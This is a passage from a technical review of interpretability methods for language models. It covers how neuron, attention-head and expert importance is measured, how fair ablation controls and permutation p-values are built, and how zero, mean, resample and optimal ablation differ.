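Testing whether activity predicts importance requires a trustworthy measure of importance. Mishra (2026) found in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* that, for models that write out their reasoning before answering, this measure depends on which tokens the researcher uses to calculate the loss. The loss on the final answer, the obvious choice, is usually close to zero because the written reasoning already states the answer and the model only has to copy it. Removing an attention head rarely changes this loss much.

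Mishra ranked attention heads in two ways, by their effect on the answer tokens and by their effect on the reasoning tokens, then removed the lowest-ranked 12% or 13% from two 1.5-billion-parameter models. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower when heads were removed using the answer ranking than when they were removed using the reasoning ranking. Results for two larger models varied too much to show whether the same is true of them.

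The effects of single neurons were even harder to measure, because the median effect of removing one was 0.000024 nats, about a quarter of what rounding errors alone could produce. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.06, so they were essentially noise, while rankings of groups of 100 neurons had a correlation of 0.78. Attribution scores, which take less compute than ablation, didn't solve the problem, as their correlation with the effects of real ablation was only 0.65 for single neurons.

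Mishra also reports that individual effects cancel out. In all 50 groups tested, the neurons' individual effects added up to a negative number, which would mean that removing them helps, yet removing the whole group usually hurt. The effects may really cancel out, but a small, consistent rounding error added up 100 times would produce the same pattern. It is safer to conclude that researchers can't test whether activity predicts the importance of single neurons if measurements of that importance disagree.

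### Neurons for Chinese and English

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, activity and attribution gave different results for neurons selective for Chinese or English. The paper used 32 sentences in each language to find the neurons and 12 others to test the effect of setting them to zero.

Removing the Chinese-selective neurons identified by attribution scores hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, sometimes by a wide margin. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it raised the loss on one Chinese sentence by an average of 10.7 nats per token, compared with 0.5 for an English one. Removing the English-selective neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five models, but the sum of the differences for the two sets of neurons was significantly positive in all 17. Each model therefore has some language-selective neurons, although only the Chinese set shows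 the effect reliably by itself.

This asymmetry could arise if Chinese were more fragile than English in these models. Suppose removing either set of neurons raises the loss on Chinese by an extra amount. This makes the Chinese-selective neurons look more selective and the English-selective ones less selective by the same amount, so the effect cancels when the two differences are added. In Llama 3.1 70B, the differences were 8.8 for Chinese and −4.2 for English. If the extra loss on Chinese were 6.5 each time, both sets would be equally selective, at 2.3. The paper compared its ablations with random ones of the same size, but removing random neurons usually does too little damage to reveal a difference in fragility.

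Ranking neurons by activity instead removed the asymmetry. The paper says the asymmetry flipped, but the result was a tie, with seven of nine models significant for each language. With 12 test sentences per language, a few models could easily cross the significance threshold in either direction.

The paper's main experiment concerns concept directions, where the size of a signal caused a similar problem. To find a direction for Paris, researchers take the average residual stream on sentences about Paris and subtract the average on neutral sentences. Adding the result to the stream makes the model more likely to mention Paris. With the directions added at their raw size, this effect seemed to grow with model size across the Qwen3 family. But the added vector was anywhere from 12% to 27% as long as the stream itself, so the models had not received comparable treatment. The paper applied four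 controls:

- It chose the layer and strength using some concepts and measured the effect on others.
- It scaled every added vector to a fixed fraction of the stream's length.
- It required the Paris direction to favour Paris over Tokyo and the Tokyo direction to do the reverse, while random directions did neither.
- It compared the results with those for made-up concepts or shuffled labels, and gave confidence intervals.

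Under these controls, between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed in each Qwen3 model up to 14 billion parameters. There was no significant trend by size, but the interval was wide enough to allow a moderate increase with size. Single neurons were much less effective than directions. Fixing the activation of the neuron most selective for a concept made the text worse without bringing up the concept, so a neuron can respond to a concept without being able to produce it.

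### Which experts matter at a given token?

Mixture-of-experts models provide a different kind of test, because the router decides which experts are active and how much each one contributes. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum over the selected experts:

output = sum of (routing weight × expert's output)

Engineers who want to shrink these models often delete the least-used experts, assuming that they matter least. In the workshop paper *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this assumption at individual tokens in three models. OLMoE-1B-7B sends each token to 8 of 64 experts in a layer, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B to 4 of 60, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite to 6 of 64. The last two also have experts that process every token, and Engmann and colleagues left those experts alone.

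They calculated four activity statistics for each expert over a large body of text:

- the share of tokens that the router sends to it
- the size of its activations
- its average routing weight when active
- the standard deviation of its activations

For each statistic, they tested five layers per model, spread from the first usable layer to the last, and 200 token positions per layer. At each position, they set the output of the highest-ranked active expert to zero and recorded the change in loss, then did the same for the lowest-ranked active expert. If the statistic predicts importance, the first change should be larger on average. They reported the result as Cohen's d, here the average difference between the two changes divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

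Testing four statistics at five layers in three models gave 60 results. Each model had 20 tests, so Engmann and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 20, to 0.0025. They also required each result to hold under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, because a few extreme values affect it less. None of the 60 results passed, and every effect size d was below 0.23. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.23 would mean the higher-ranked expert was more important at about 59% of positions, compared with 50% by chance.

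To check that the experiment could detect an effect, the researchers repeated it using the routing weight at the token in question instead of an average over the text. This weight predicted importance in OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013), but it didn't pass the test in any other layer or model. An engineer couldn't use it to decide in advance which experts to delete, because it exists only once the model is processing the token.

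The successful result for the routing weight in OLMoE differs less from the 60 failures than Engmann and colleagues suggest. The largest of the 60 effects was 0.222, for the standard deviation of activations in Qwen's last layer, and its p-value of 0.002 met the corrected threshold. They rejected it because the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.036. But the same test gave p = 0.019 for the routing weight, where the corrected threshold was 0.01. Both effects fail if the Wilcoxon result has to meet the corrected threshold, and both pass if it only has to be below 0.05.

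For the size of activations, 14 of the 15 effects were positive, with an average d of about 0.06, although Engmann and colleagues describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent, as one would expect if there were no real effect. If the results were independent, chance would produce at least 14 positives about once in 2,000 times, but they may not be independent if they share token positions. Activity probably does predict importance at a token, but too weakly to be of much use for choosing an expert. This is compatible with the paper's final claim, which is only that no statistic had a reliably positive effect. Engmann and colleagues note that their intervals extend about 0.14 either side of each estimate.

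Removing experts with larger routing weights moved the residual stream further at every tested layer of OLMoE and Qwen. Removing an expert from OLMoE's last layer moved it 41 times as far as removing one from the first. The effect grew similarly across Qwen's layers, but Qwen's routing weights still didn't reliably predict the change in loss. A unit can therefore change the residual stream a lot while having only a small effect on the prediction.

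### Redundant experts

Redundancy explains part of the negative result. In another experiment on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed one to seven of a token's eight active experts, starting with the highest routing weight. They did this at 500 positions, one layer at a time, in five layers between 0 and 9. Removing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats in any of these layers, which corresponds to about an 8% fall in the probability of the right token. If nearly any expert can be removed harmlessly, ranking experts by activity and picking them at random will both look successful.

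In the last layer, by contrast, removing two experts raised the average loss by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431. The median rise was still below 0.02, so a minority of tokens accounted for most of the increase. At the worst 5% of positions, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token to about a fourteenth of its original value or less. In the earlier layers, the 95th percentile rise was up to about 0.7 nats. The experts described as "redundant" are therefore unnecessary for most tokens but not all.

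Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because the four activity statistics also failed in OLMoE's last layer, where removing experts did matter (the effects ranged from −0.095 to 0.051).

Engineers may still be right to delete rarely used experts. Engmann and colleagues compared only experts that were active at the same token, but deleting an expert removes it from every token. Suppose two experts each reduce the loss by 0.01 nats whenever they are active, and one is active on 20% of tokens and the other on 2%. At a token where both are active, usage doesn't predict which matters more, because they matter equally. Over the whole text, however, deleting the first increases the total loss ten times as much as deleting the second.

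Engmann and colleagues accept that their result doesn't refute pruning in practice, which removes many experts at once and then retrains the model. They also limit it to highly redundant models, in which each token uses 6.7% to 12.5% of the experts. Activity may be a better guide in models with fewer experts, such as Mixtral 8x7B. They don't claim to know why OLMoE's last layer behaves differently, because three models are too few to identify a cause.

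### A comparison with inactive experts

Engmann and colleagues compared experts that were active at the same token, so either one could have affected the prediction. The comparison in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) lacked that safeguard. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained small models (76 to 84 million parameters) with 1,024 very simple experts in each of eight layers. They identified experts that seemed to specialise in categories of words, prevented the router from choosing one of them, and measured the probability of words in that expert's category on relevant prompts.

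Blocking an expert for words about time cut the probability of those words by 33.7%, and blocking one for place names cut the probability of place names by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert changed neither probability. It also left the model's output probabilities as a whole unchanged to three decimal places, which is suspicious because removing a working part of a network normally changes its output.

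Blocking the random experts probably had almost no effect because they weren't active. Each token uses at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, or about 1%, and blocking an expert that the router wasn't going to choose has no effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't report whether their random experts were active on the test prompts. However, two of the experts they chose themselves, for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover", also had almost no effect when blocked, and they attribute this to the router rarely selecting those experts on the prompts. A random expert would rarely be selected either, so the control couldn't have shown an effect even if every active expert mattered equally.

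Another of their experiments is closer to a fair comparison. For each prompt, they disabled the active expert with the highest routing weight in each layer, whatever its apparent speciality. In the first layer, this shifted the output by an average of 0.232, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Blocking the time expert shifted it by 0.139. So disabling an active expert can have a large effect even when it isn't chosen by category.

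Ternovtsii and Bilak have better evidence that the time expert promotes words about time. They biased the router towards it on 44 varied prompts, including unrelated ones such as the start of a recipe. The probability of time words rose on 98% of the prompts, with a median increase of 321%. It is still unknown whether the 33.7% fall was specific to that expert. Testing this would require blocking other experts that were active on the same prompts and measuring how far the probability of time words fell.

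## How is a fair control for an ablation built?

Ternovtsii and Bilak's random experts made a poor control because blocking an inactive expert can't change anything. A fair control removes units whose loss could do as much damage as losing the chosen ones, but for some reason other than the claimed function, so researchers look for units that resemble the chosen ones in everything except that function. The table lists the main controls, roughly from weakest to strongest.

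| Control | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random units, equal in number | Removing any units does this much harm | The chosen units may be in a more important layer or of a more important type |
| Random units of the same type and layer | The layer matters, whichever units go | The chosen units may be more active than their neighbours |
| Units with activations of the same size | Large activations do the harm by themselves | Later weights may amplify the chosen units more |
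| Units that write equally large vectors to the residual stream | Removing that much of the stream does the harm | The chosen units may serve every task |
| The same units, tested on a different task | The units serve every task | They may carry the answer, or general context, and not the computation |
| Patches from prompts with the same answer but a different computation | The units carry only the answer | The result may not extend to other prompts or models |

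The first four controls ablate different units on the same task. A study needs the last two in addition to matched units because they ablate the original units on a different task or prompt.

If ablating a circuit has a larger effect than ablating a random set of units, that may only confirm what researchers already know. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* contrasts benchmark models, which include a field's existing knowledge, with strawman models. A random set of units is often a strawman because researchers already expect some layers to matter more than others, and some did in Eswar and colleagues' pruning experiment.

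### Removing the right head and measuring the damage

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) combines several of these controls in a small experiment on GPT-2 small. Each prompt is four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, such as "river table green house. river table green". The model should continue with "house", which is the kind of copying that induction heads do.

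Huang first audited an existing program and found a fault in its ablation. The program claimed to remove one head but instead removed a little of every head's contribution, because its hook (the code that alters activations as the model runs) was in the wrong place. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes the heads together and gives another 768 numbers. To remove the first head, the program should have set the first 64 numbers to zero before the projection, but it did so afterwards, when the heads were already mixed.

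Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with the misplaced hook correlated at only 0.057 with the correct effects, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. No later control would have fixed this, because even with perfectly matched comparison heads, the experiment would still have tested the wrong thing.

Accuracy can also hide the damage an ablation does. GPT-2 small copied the right word 99.5% of the time but answered none of 200 simple addition problems correctly. An ablation can't lower accuracy on the addition problems, and it lowers accuracy on copying only if it changes the model's first choice. The average log-probability of the right word in the copying task was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. If removing a head lowers the log-probability by 0.41 nats, the probability drops to 0.29, and the right word may still be the model's first choice. Huang therefore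 measured changes in log-probability.

### Random and layer-matched heads

Huang divided 200 copying examples into a discovery half and a held-out half before measuring any head. On the discovery half, he or she set each head to zero in turn and picked the five whose removal did the most damage. Three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. On the held-out half, removing one of these heads did 0.412 nats of damage on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474).

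Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model. Their effects averaged 0.029 nats, with 90% between −0.033 and 0.113. For the layer-matched control, Huang drew another 1,000 sets, each with three heads from the first layer, one from the second and one from the last, excluding the original five. These effects averaged 0.051 nats, with 90% between 0.001 and 0.098. The original five heads' effect was about eight times this layer-matched average.

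The layer-matched draws left out the chosen heads, but the random draws could include them. The five chosen heads alone account for about half of the 0.029 average (5 × 0.412 / 144 = 0.014). A control that may contain the chosen units makes them look less unusual than they are.

Neither control needed further runs of the model, because Huang had already measured every head and could average five stored numbers for each draw. But Huang never removed the five heads together. If two of them can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing both could do far more damage than their separate effects suggest. The 0.412 therefore describes a typical head among the five and gives little information about the five as a circuit.

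Layer matching also becomes difficult when the chosen set is large. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed up to 512 "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The control removed an equal number of other heads from each layer. But in some late layers, more than half of the heads were receiver heads, so there weren't enough others. In those layers, the control used the heads that scored lowest on the selection measure, even though some of them were also receiver heads. If 60% of a layer's heads are receiver heads, and the control set is the same size, at least 20% of the layer's heads must be in both sets. The two sets then differ less than they should, which tends to hide a real effect.

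### From control draws to a p-value

Huang turned the comparison into a p-value with this formula:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of control draws and k is the number with an effect at least as large as the chosen set's. None of the 1,000 random sets or the layer-matched sets reached 0.412 nats, so k = 0 and p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001, for both controls.

The added ones count the chosen set as one of the draws. If there is nothing special about it, each of Huang's 1,001 sets is equally likely to come first, so the chosen one has a 1 in 1,001 chance of doing so. Without the added ones, p would be exactly zero, which would mean that chance could never produce such a result. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), most published p-values from tests of this kind are too low by about 1/B. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected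 formula is exact for permutation tests under certain conditions, including that no two draws are equivalent.

The formula also sets a minimum for p, which is 1/21 (0.048) with 20 draws and 1/251 (0.004) with 250. This minimum limited *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026), a study of vision-language models. Kadir and Sonntag used 12 versions of a selection method to find sets of 100 heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. They then stopped each set from attending to the image at all and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

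The two best sets lowered it by 0.116 and 0.126 more than they did when the image was irrelevant, while layer-matched random sets had almost no effect. After correction for testing 12 sets, only these two remained significant, at p = 0.048. However, Kadir and Sonntag compared these two with 250 random sets and the other ten with only 20 each. The other ten could not have passed however large their effects, because the lowest p-value possible with 20 random sets is about ten times the corrected threshold.

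A single random draw can be misleading if random sets vary a lot. In a second test, Kadir and Sonntag forced the heads to attend to one part of the image and checked whether the model's answer followed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the 12 chosen sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual layer-matched random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84. Depending on which random set they drew, a researcher using only one could have concluded that all 12 chosen sets worked or that none did. When each chosen set was compared with 20 random draws, none was significantly better than random. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier papers on such heads had each relied on one random draw.

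### Testing units on the data that selected them

Huang's p-value would have been meaningless without the held-out half. The five heads were chosen for having the largest effects on the discovery half, so no other five could score higher there. The formula would give p = 0.001 on that half even if every difference between heads were random noise.

The size of the effect would also be wrong. Suppose none of the 144 heads matters and each measured effect is just noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The top five will still average about 0.11 nats, because the researcher has picked the five highest measurements. The same heads will average about zero on new examples.

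Neuroscientists have long had trouble with this problem, which they call circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a researcher who finds no overall change in a group of neurons after a treatment, then splits them into low and high groups by their activity beforehand. Activity now seems to rise in the low group and fall in the high group. This can happen even if the treatment has no effect, since some neurons are in the low group only because of a chance low reading, and their next reading will probably be higher.

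Researchers who work with brain recordings face a similar temptation to look at the data first and then analyse only the time window where two conditions differ most. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) links this practice to findings that fail to replicate. Picking five heads from 144 is the same kind of choice as picking the best window.

Researchers can sometimes use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to a blanket ban on this "double dipping", and cites a well-known definition under which it invalidates a test only if the test statistic depends on the selection criterion when there is no real effect. A researcher who chose heads by the size of their weights, without running the model, could test them on all 200 examples.

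Selection inflates an effect more when the measurements are noisier. Huang's rankings of heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so luck contributed little to the ranking. Mishra's rankings of single neurons hardly agreed, so the top few neurons from one half would probably be unremarkable in the other. But held-out data protects only against this kind of luck. Both of Huang's halves used the same sentence pattern, so the result may not carry over to copying in ordinary text.

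### Matching on activity and output

None of Huang's controls accounted for activity level. Whether a finding survives can depend on which property the controls match. Bektursun (2026) found this for one attention head in the paper *Borrowed Geometry*. Bektursun took a single layer of Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, kept its weights fixed and trained small components around it so that it could control a simulated robot arm. The arm moved its cubes correctly in 63.3% of 30 trials. Setting head 28 to zero lowered the success rate by 53.3 percentage points, to 10.0%.

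For each of three properties, Bektursun found the three other heads in the layer that were closest to head 28, and compared the damage from removing them:

| Property matched | Comparison heads | Their average drop (points) | Head 28's drop as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of activations | 19, 8, 5 | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| Variability of activations | 8, 5, 19 | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| Size of output-projection weights | 25, 18, 22 | 45.6 | 1.2 |

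Head 28 looks special when compared with heads matched to it on activations, but ordinary when compared with heads matched on output weights. Ablating two of the three heads matched on output weights did more damage than ablating head 28. The two activation controls count as one because they use the same three heads.

The size of what a head writes to the residual stream depends on both its activations and its output weights, so a control head matched on only one of these can write a very different amount. Suppose heads A and B both have an activation of 10, but A's weights double it and B's halve it, so A writes 20 and B writes 5. Matching on activation would pair them, although removing A takes four times as much out of the stream. Head C, with an activation of 2.5 and weights that multiply it by eight, would be a better match for A because it also writes 20.

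This result comes from one head in one preprint, and each comparison uses three heads with 30 trials per head. The ratio of 1.2 may be partly luck, because across all 32 heads in the layer, the size of the output weights did not predict the damage once Bektursun accounted for the other properties (p = 0.75). The effect of removing head 28 was also larger than average in this agent. Removing it did 3.2 times as much damage as removing head 5, which was not a matched control, but the average ratio over five separately trained agents was 1.82.

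A control can be matched directly on what the ablation removes from the residual stream. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, while testing whether a model's written reasoning draws on the same internal concepts as its direct answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few features from a long list. They took the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning, removed them during the direct answer, and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

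Their norm-matched control removes other features that were active during the direct answer:

1. Add up the vectors that the shared features contribute to the residual stream, and measure the length (norm) of the total. This is the target.
2. Put the features that were active only in the direct answer in random order.
3. Add them to the control set one at a time, measuring the length of their combined vector after each addition.
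4. Stop when that length is within a tolerance τ of the target. With a target of 10 and a tolerance of 10%, any length from 9 to 11 will do.
5. Subtract the combined vector from the stream and record the fall in the answer's probability.

The third step measures the combined vector because the individual lengths can't just be added. Two vectors of length 6 and 8 at right angles add to a vector of length 10, and vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel.

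For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability by 0.924 on average, and removing the norm-matched control features lowered it by 0.139. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.371 and 0.173. The control therefore had almost half the effect of removing the shared features in Llama, although Wang and colleagues describe the control effects as close to zero.

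Llama also had too few non-shared features for a proper match. On these questions, it averaged 13.5 shared features and 5.2 non-shared ones. In 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, there were fewer non-shared features than shared ones on average. The algorithm doesn't specify what to do if it runs out of features before reaching the target, and when that happens the control removes less than it should.

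Size may still be involved, because removing the most active features, whether shared or not, had about the same effect as removing the shared ones (0.935 for Qwen and 0.366 for Llama). Wang and colleagues conclude that the shared features are nearly as important as the largest ones, despite not being chosen for size. But the shared features may be the largest ones, in which case the others would be too small to match them. The best evidence against this comes from school mathematics problems, where Qwen3-8B had twice as many other features as shared ones. Removing the shared features still did more damage there (0.169, against 0.066 for the others).

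### When matching goes too far

Suppose that salt causes strokes by raising blood pressure. If researchers compare people who eat a lot of salt with people who eat little but have equally high blood pressure, they will see hardly any effect of salt, because they have matched on a mediator, a step through which the cause produces its effect. *A simulation study on matched case-control designs* found that when the matching variable was a mediator, only the analysis that neither matched on it nor adjusted for it gave an unbiased estimate. As the title of *Not always towards the null* indicates, this kind of bias doesn't always shrink an effect, so researchers can't treat a matched result as a minimum estimate of the effect.

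Activity can be a mediator in the same way. A name mover head in GPT-2 small affects the answer by writing a large vector that favours the right name. If a researcher chooses control heads that write equally large vectors on the same sentences, the closest matches may well be other name movers or negative name movers, which belong to the same circuit. Removing them would affect the answer too, so the original head would look unremarkable by comparison.

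Whether to match controls on activity therefore depends on the claim. Matching is appropriate for testing whether the damage comes from losing particular information or just from losing a lot of the residual stream, but not for measuring how much the task depends on a head in total. A reasonable compromise is to match on activity over ordinary text unrelated to the task. This corrects for units that are highly active on everything, but keeps any extra activity that the task causes.

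Kadir and Sonntag's second control for image heads is close to this compromise. They had selected heads that attend to the relevant part of an image, and they matched the random heads to these on total attention to the image. Every effect of blocking the heads' attention to the image survived this control.

### A different task as the control

A comparison with matched units can't show whether the chosen units serve only one task. To test this, Huang removed the same five heads while GPT-2 small worked on addition problems such as "3+14=". Removing them damaged copying by 0.412 nats and arithmetic by 0.273, about two-thirds as much. The difference, 0.139 nats, is the specificity score.

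Random sets of five heads scored 0.011 on average but varied widely, with 90% between −0.130 and 0.163. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 scored at least as high as the chosen set, giving a p-value of 0.078 (78/1,001). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. Ablating the chosen heads again damaged copying more than ablating random or layer-matched heads did (p = 0.001 for both). But the specificity score fell to 0.056, and 273 of the 1,000 random sets scored at least as high, raising the p-value to 0.274. The heads clearly matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that they matter more for copying than for arithmetic.

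Arithmetic was a poor choice of control task because GPT-2 small can't do it. A lower log-probability for the right answer may therefore reflect a lower probability for numbers in general rather than a lost ability. A better control would be a task that the model does well and whose prompts look similar. Huang also compared the chosen heads' specificity only with that of heads drawn from the whole model. Four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, and a layer-matched comparison would have shown whether other early heads are equally unspecific.

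The same procedure gave a different answer for DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads. The misplaced hook was just as misleading, with a correlation of 0.001 and again no shared heads in the top five. Ablating the five heads chosen with the correct method worsened copying by 0.586 nats, compared with 0.080 for random heads and 0.054 for layer-matched ones. This time their specificity score was 0.492, against 0.023 for random sets (p = 0.001), so ablating them did little damage to arithmetic. DistilGPT2 couldn't add either, so the same doubt about the control task applies, but that doubt less easily explains a gap this large.

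### Same answer, different computation

Even a head that matters for only one task may not carry out the computation that defines that task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, searched three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that handle particular kinds of problem. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing five heads chosen for clock arithmetic worsened performance by 1.875 nats on those problems and by at most 0.486 on any other kind. Restoring the leading head's normal activations while the model read the prompt recovered 82% of the lost performance.

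If that head signals addition, patching its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke made this patch and measured whether the addition answer became more likely. A rise could have other causes, so the test needs controls that change the source of the patch.

The same-answer control tests whether the head carries the answer itself. Suppose the model is working on 8 − 3, and a patch from 8 + 3 makes "11" more likely. The head may have carried either "add" or "11". A patch from 15 − 4 can distinguish these because it has the same answer but involves no addition. If it raises "11" by as much, the head wasn't carrying the operation. Quirke also used random changes of matched size and a same-computation control, in which the source uses the same operation as the target but in a different form.

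For the clock problems, the patch from an addition prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, making it more than three times as likely. But the same-computation control raised it by 1.338 nats, so the head was moving something general about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. In another Qwen head, Quirke found a set of directions related to choosing items by order, such as the largest of several numbers. Adding them raised the score of the intended answer by 0.222 nats, but same-answer controls did about as much, and on the hardest prompts the model's preferred answer never changed.

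Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and problem type, and no head cleanly transferred its computation in any of them. This doesn't prove that no head could, because the method may be too weak to override a clear instruction even if a head does carry the operation. The same general method raised Qwen's success rate on a known task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly called for the opposite, as the subtraction prompts do. The controls are more informative when a patch appears to work, because they can show that it would have had the same effect without carrying the computation.

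## Does the result depend on how a unit is switched off?

To switch off a unit in a network, an experimenter has to replace its activation with another value, which the later layers then use in their computation. Suppose a unit's activation is 12 when a statement in the prompt is true and 8 when it is false, and that both kinds of prompt are equally common. The table shows, for this invented example, how much the loss rises, in nats, when the experimenter fixes the unit at various values.

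| Value put in | Rise on true statements | Rise on false statements | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Four ways of ablating this unit give four different answers:

- Zero ablation puts in 0 and gives an importance of 2.5.
- Mean ablation puts in 10 and gives 0.35.
- Resample ablation puts in the value from a randomly chosen prompt, which is 8 half the time and 12 half the time, and gives 0.45.
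- Optimal ablation looks for the constant that does the least damage. If that is 9, it gives 0.25.

With all four methods, later layers lose the same information, because the replacement value never depends on whether the statement is true. Yet zero ablation makes the unit look ten times as important as optimal ablation does, so most of the 2.5 can't come from losing that information.

### Why zero is rarely neutral

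Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. The unit in the example is never at zero, so the 2.5 includes the effect of a value that never occurred in training.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far a replacement value is from neutral. They take two prompts that differ only in whether the statement is true and record the unit's activation on each. If m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the activation on the other prompt minus the activation on this one, then putting in the value v gives a dose of

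λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the unit its value on the opposite prompt. For a true statement in the example, m is 10 and Δ is −4. Mean ablation is then a dose of 0, and resampling is a dose of 1 or −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −5, which amounts to a signal for "false" five times as strong as any the unit normally gives.

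Mean ablation has problems too. The mean, 10, is another value the unit never takes. Ahmad and colleagues note that mean ablation is neutral only on average. When a unit's activation barely differs between the two prompts of a pair, Δ is small, so even a mean slightly off the midpoint is a large dose. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation to check its circuits but acknowledges earlier objections that the method can push a model outside its normal range and remove variation the model needs. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces an activation only with one from another input that the researcher's explanation treats as equivalent. The paper found even one of that test's two conditions much harder to satisfy.

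In an informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the choice of ablation method changed the conclusion. The experiment tested which attention head in one layer drives a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to the second occurrence of a word. Zero ablation of head 3 cut the feature's activity by 57%, compared with 12% for head 6, so head 3 seemed to be responsible. Mean ablation of head 3 instead raised the activity by 7%, and the largest change from any head was a rise of about 14%, from head 2. For a different feature, ablating head 6 cut activity by about 30% under both methods. The experiment covered only one layer of one model, and the mean-ablation result would also fit a feature that several heads drive together.

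### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the fourth method. They ask how well the model could have done at a task without the unit, and they separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the unit's information about the input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value does by itself, either because the model treats the input as a different one or because the new value clashes with other activations in a way that never happened in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the unit's activation with

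a* = the value of a that minimises the mean of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction on input x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the unit fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two predictions. The mean is over the task's inputs. The unit's importance is the mean loss at a*. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the unit's mean value.

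No method that chooses its replacement independently of the input can give a lower loss than the optimal constant, a*. Resampling, for instance, averages the loss over many constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing causes any loss above this minimum, since a* gives the model no more information about the input than the other replacements do.

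"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" measured how much GPT-2 small's loss on indirect object identification rose when each attention head or MLP block was ablated. Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that minimises the loss. For the median component, the rise in loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the rise under mean ablation, 17.7% of the rise under resampling and 11.1% of the rise under zero ablation. The paper argues that nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was therefore spoofing, meaning that the replacement value misled later layers, beyond the effect of removing the component's information.

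The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names. The correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

The choice of ablation method also affected how good Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit looked. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, a search algorithm found circuits with fewer edges and a loss 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built circuit's. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size had a loss only 29% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, their own method, because Wang and colleagues built the circuit from a detailed understanding of the model and it probably contains the important parts. But some of the circuit's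 score may come from the constants fitted for all the ablated components, which can make names in general more likely even though they can't indicate which name is right.

Optimal ablation also gave sharper results on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. In this test, the experimenter corrupts the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores the normal activations of a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's lost probability returns. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% when the corruption was random noise, but restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% when it was an optimal constant. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant, down from 7.0% with noise.

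Li and Subramani list optimal ablation as an alternative to zero ablation but check their own results with mean ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues cite optimal ablation without using it. One obstacle may be the amount of computation required. The best constants depend on which other components are ablated, so a search such as ACDC, which tests one edge at a time, would have to refit them for every candidate circuit.

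### How far the scores of published circuits move

Testing a whole circuit involves more choices than the replacement value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

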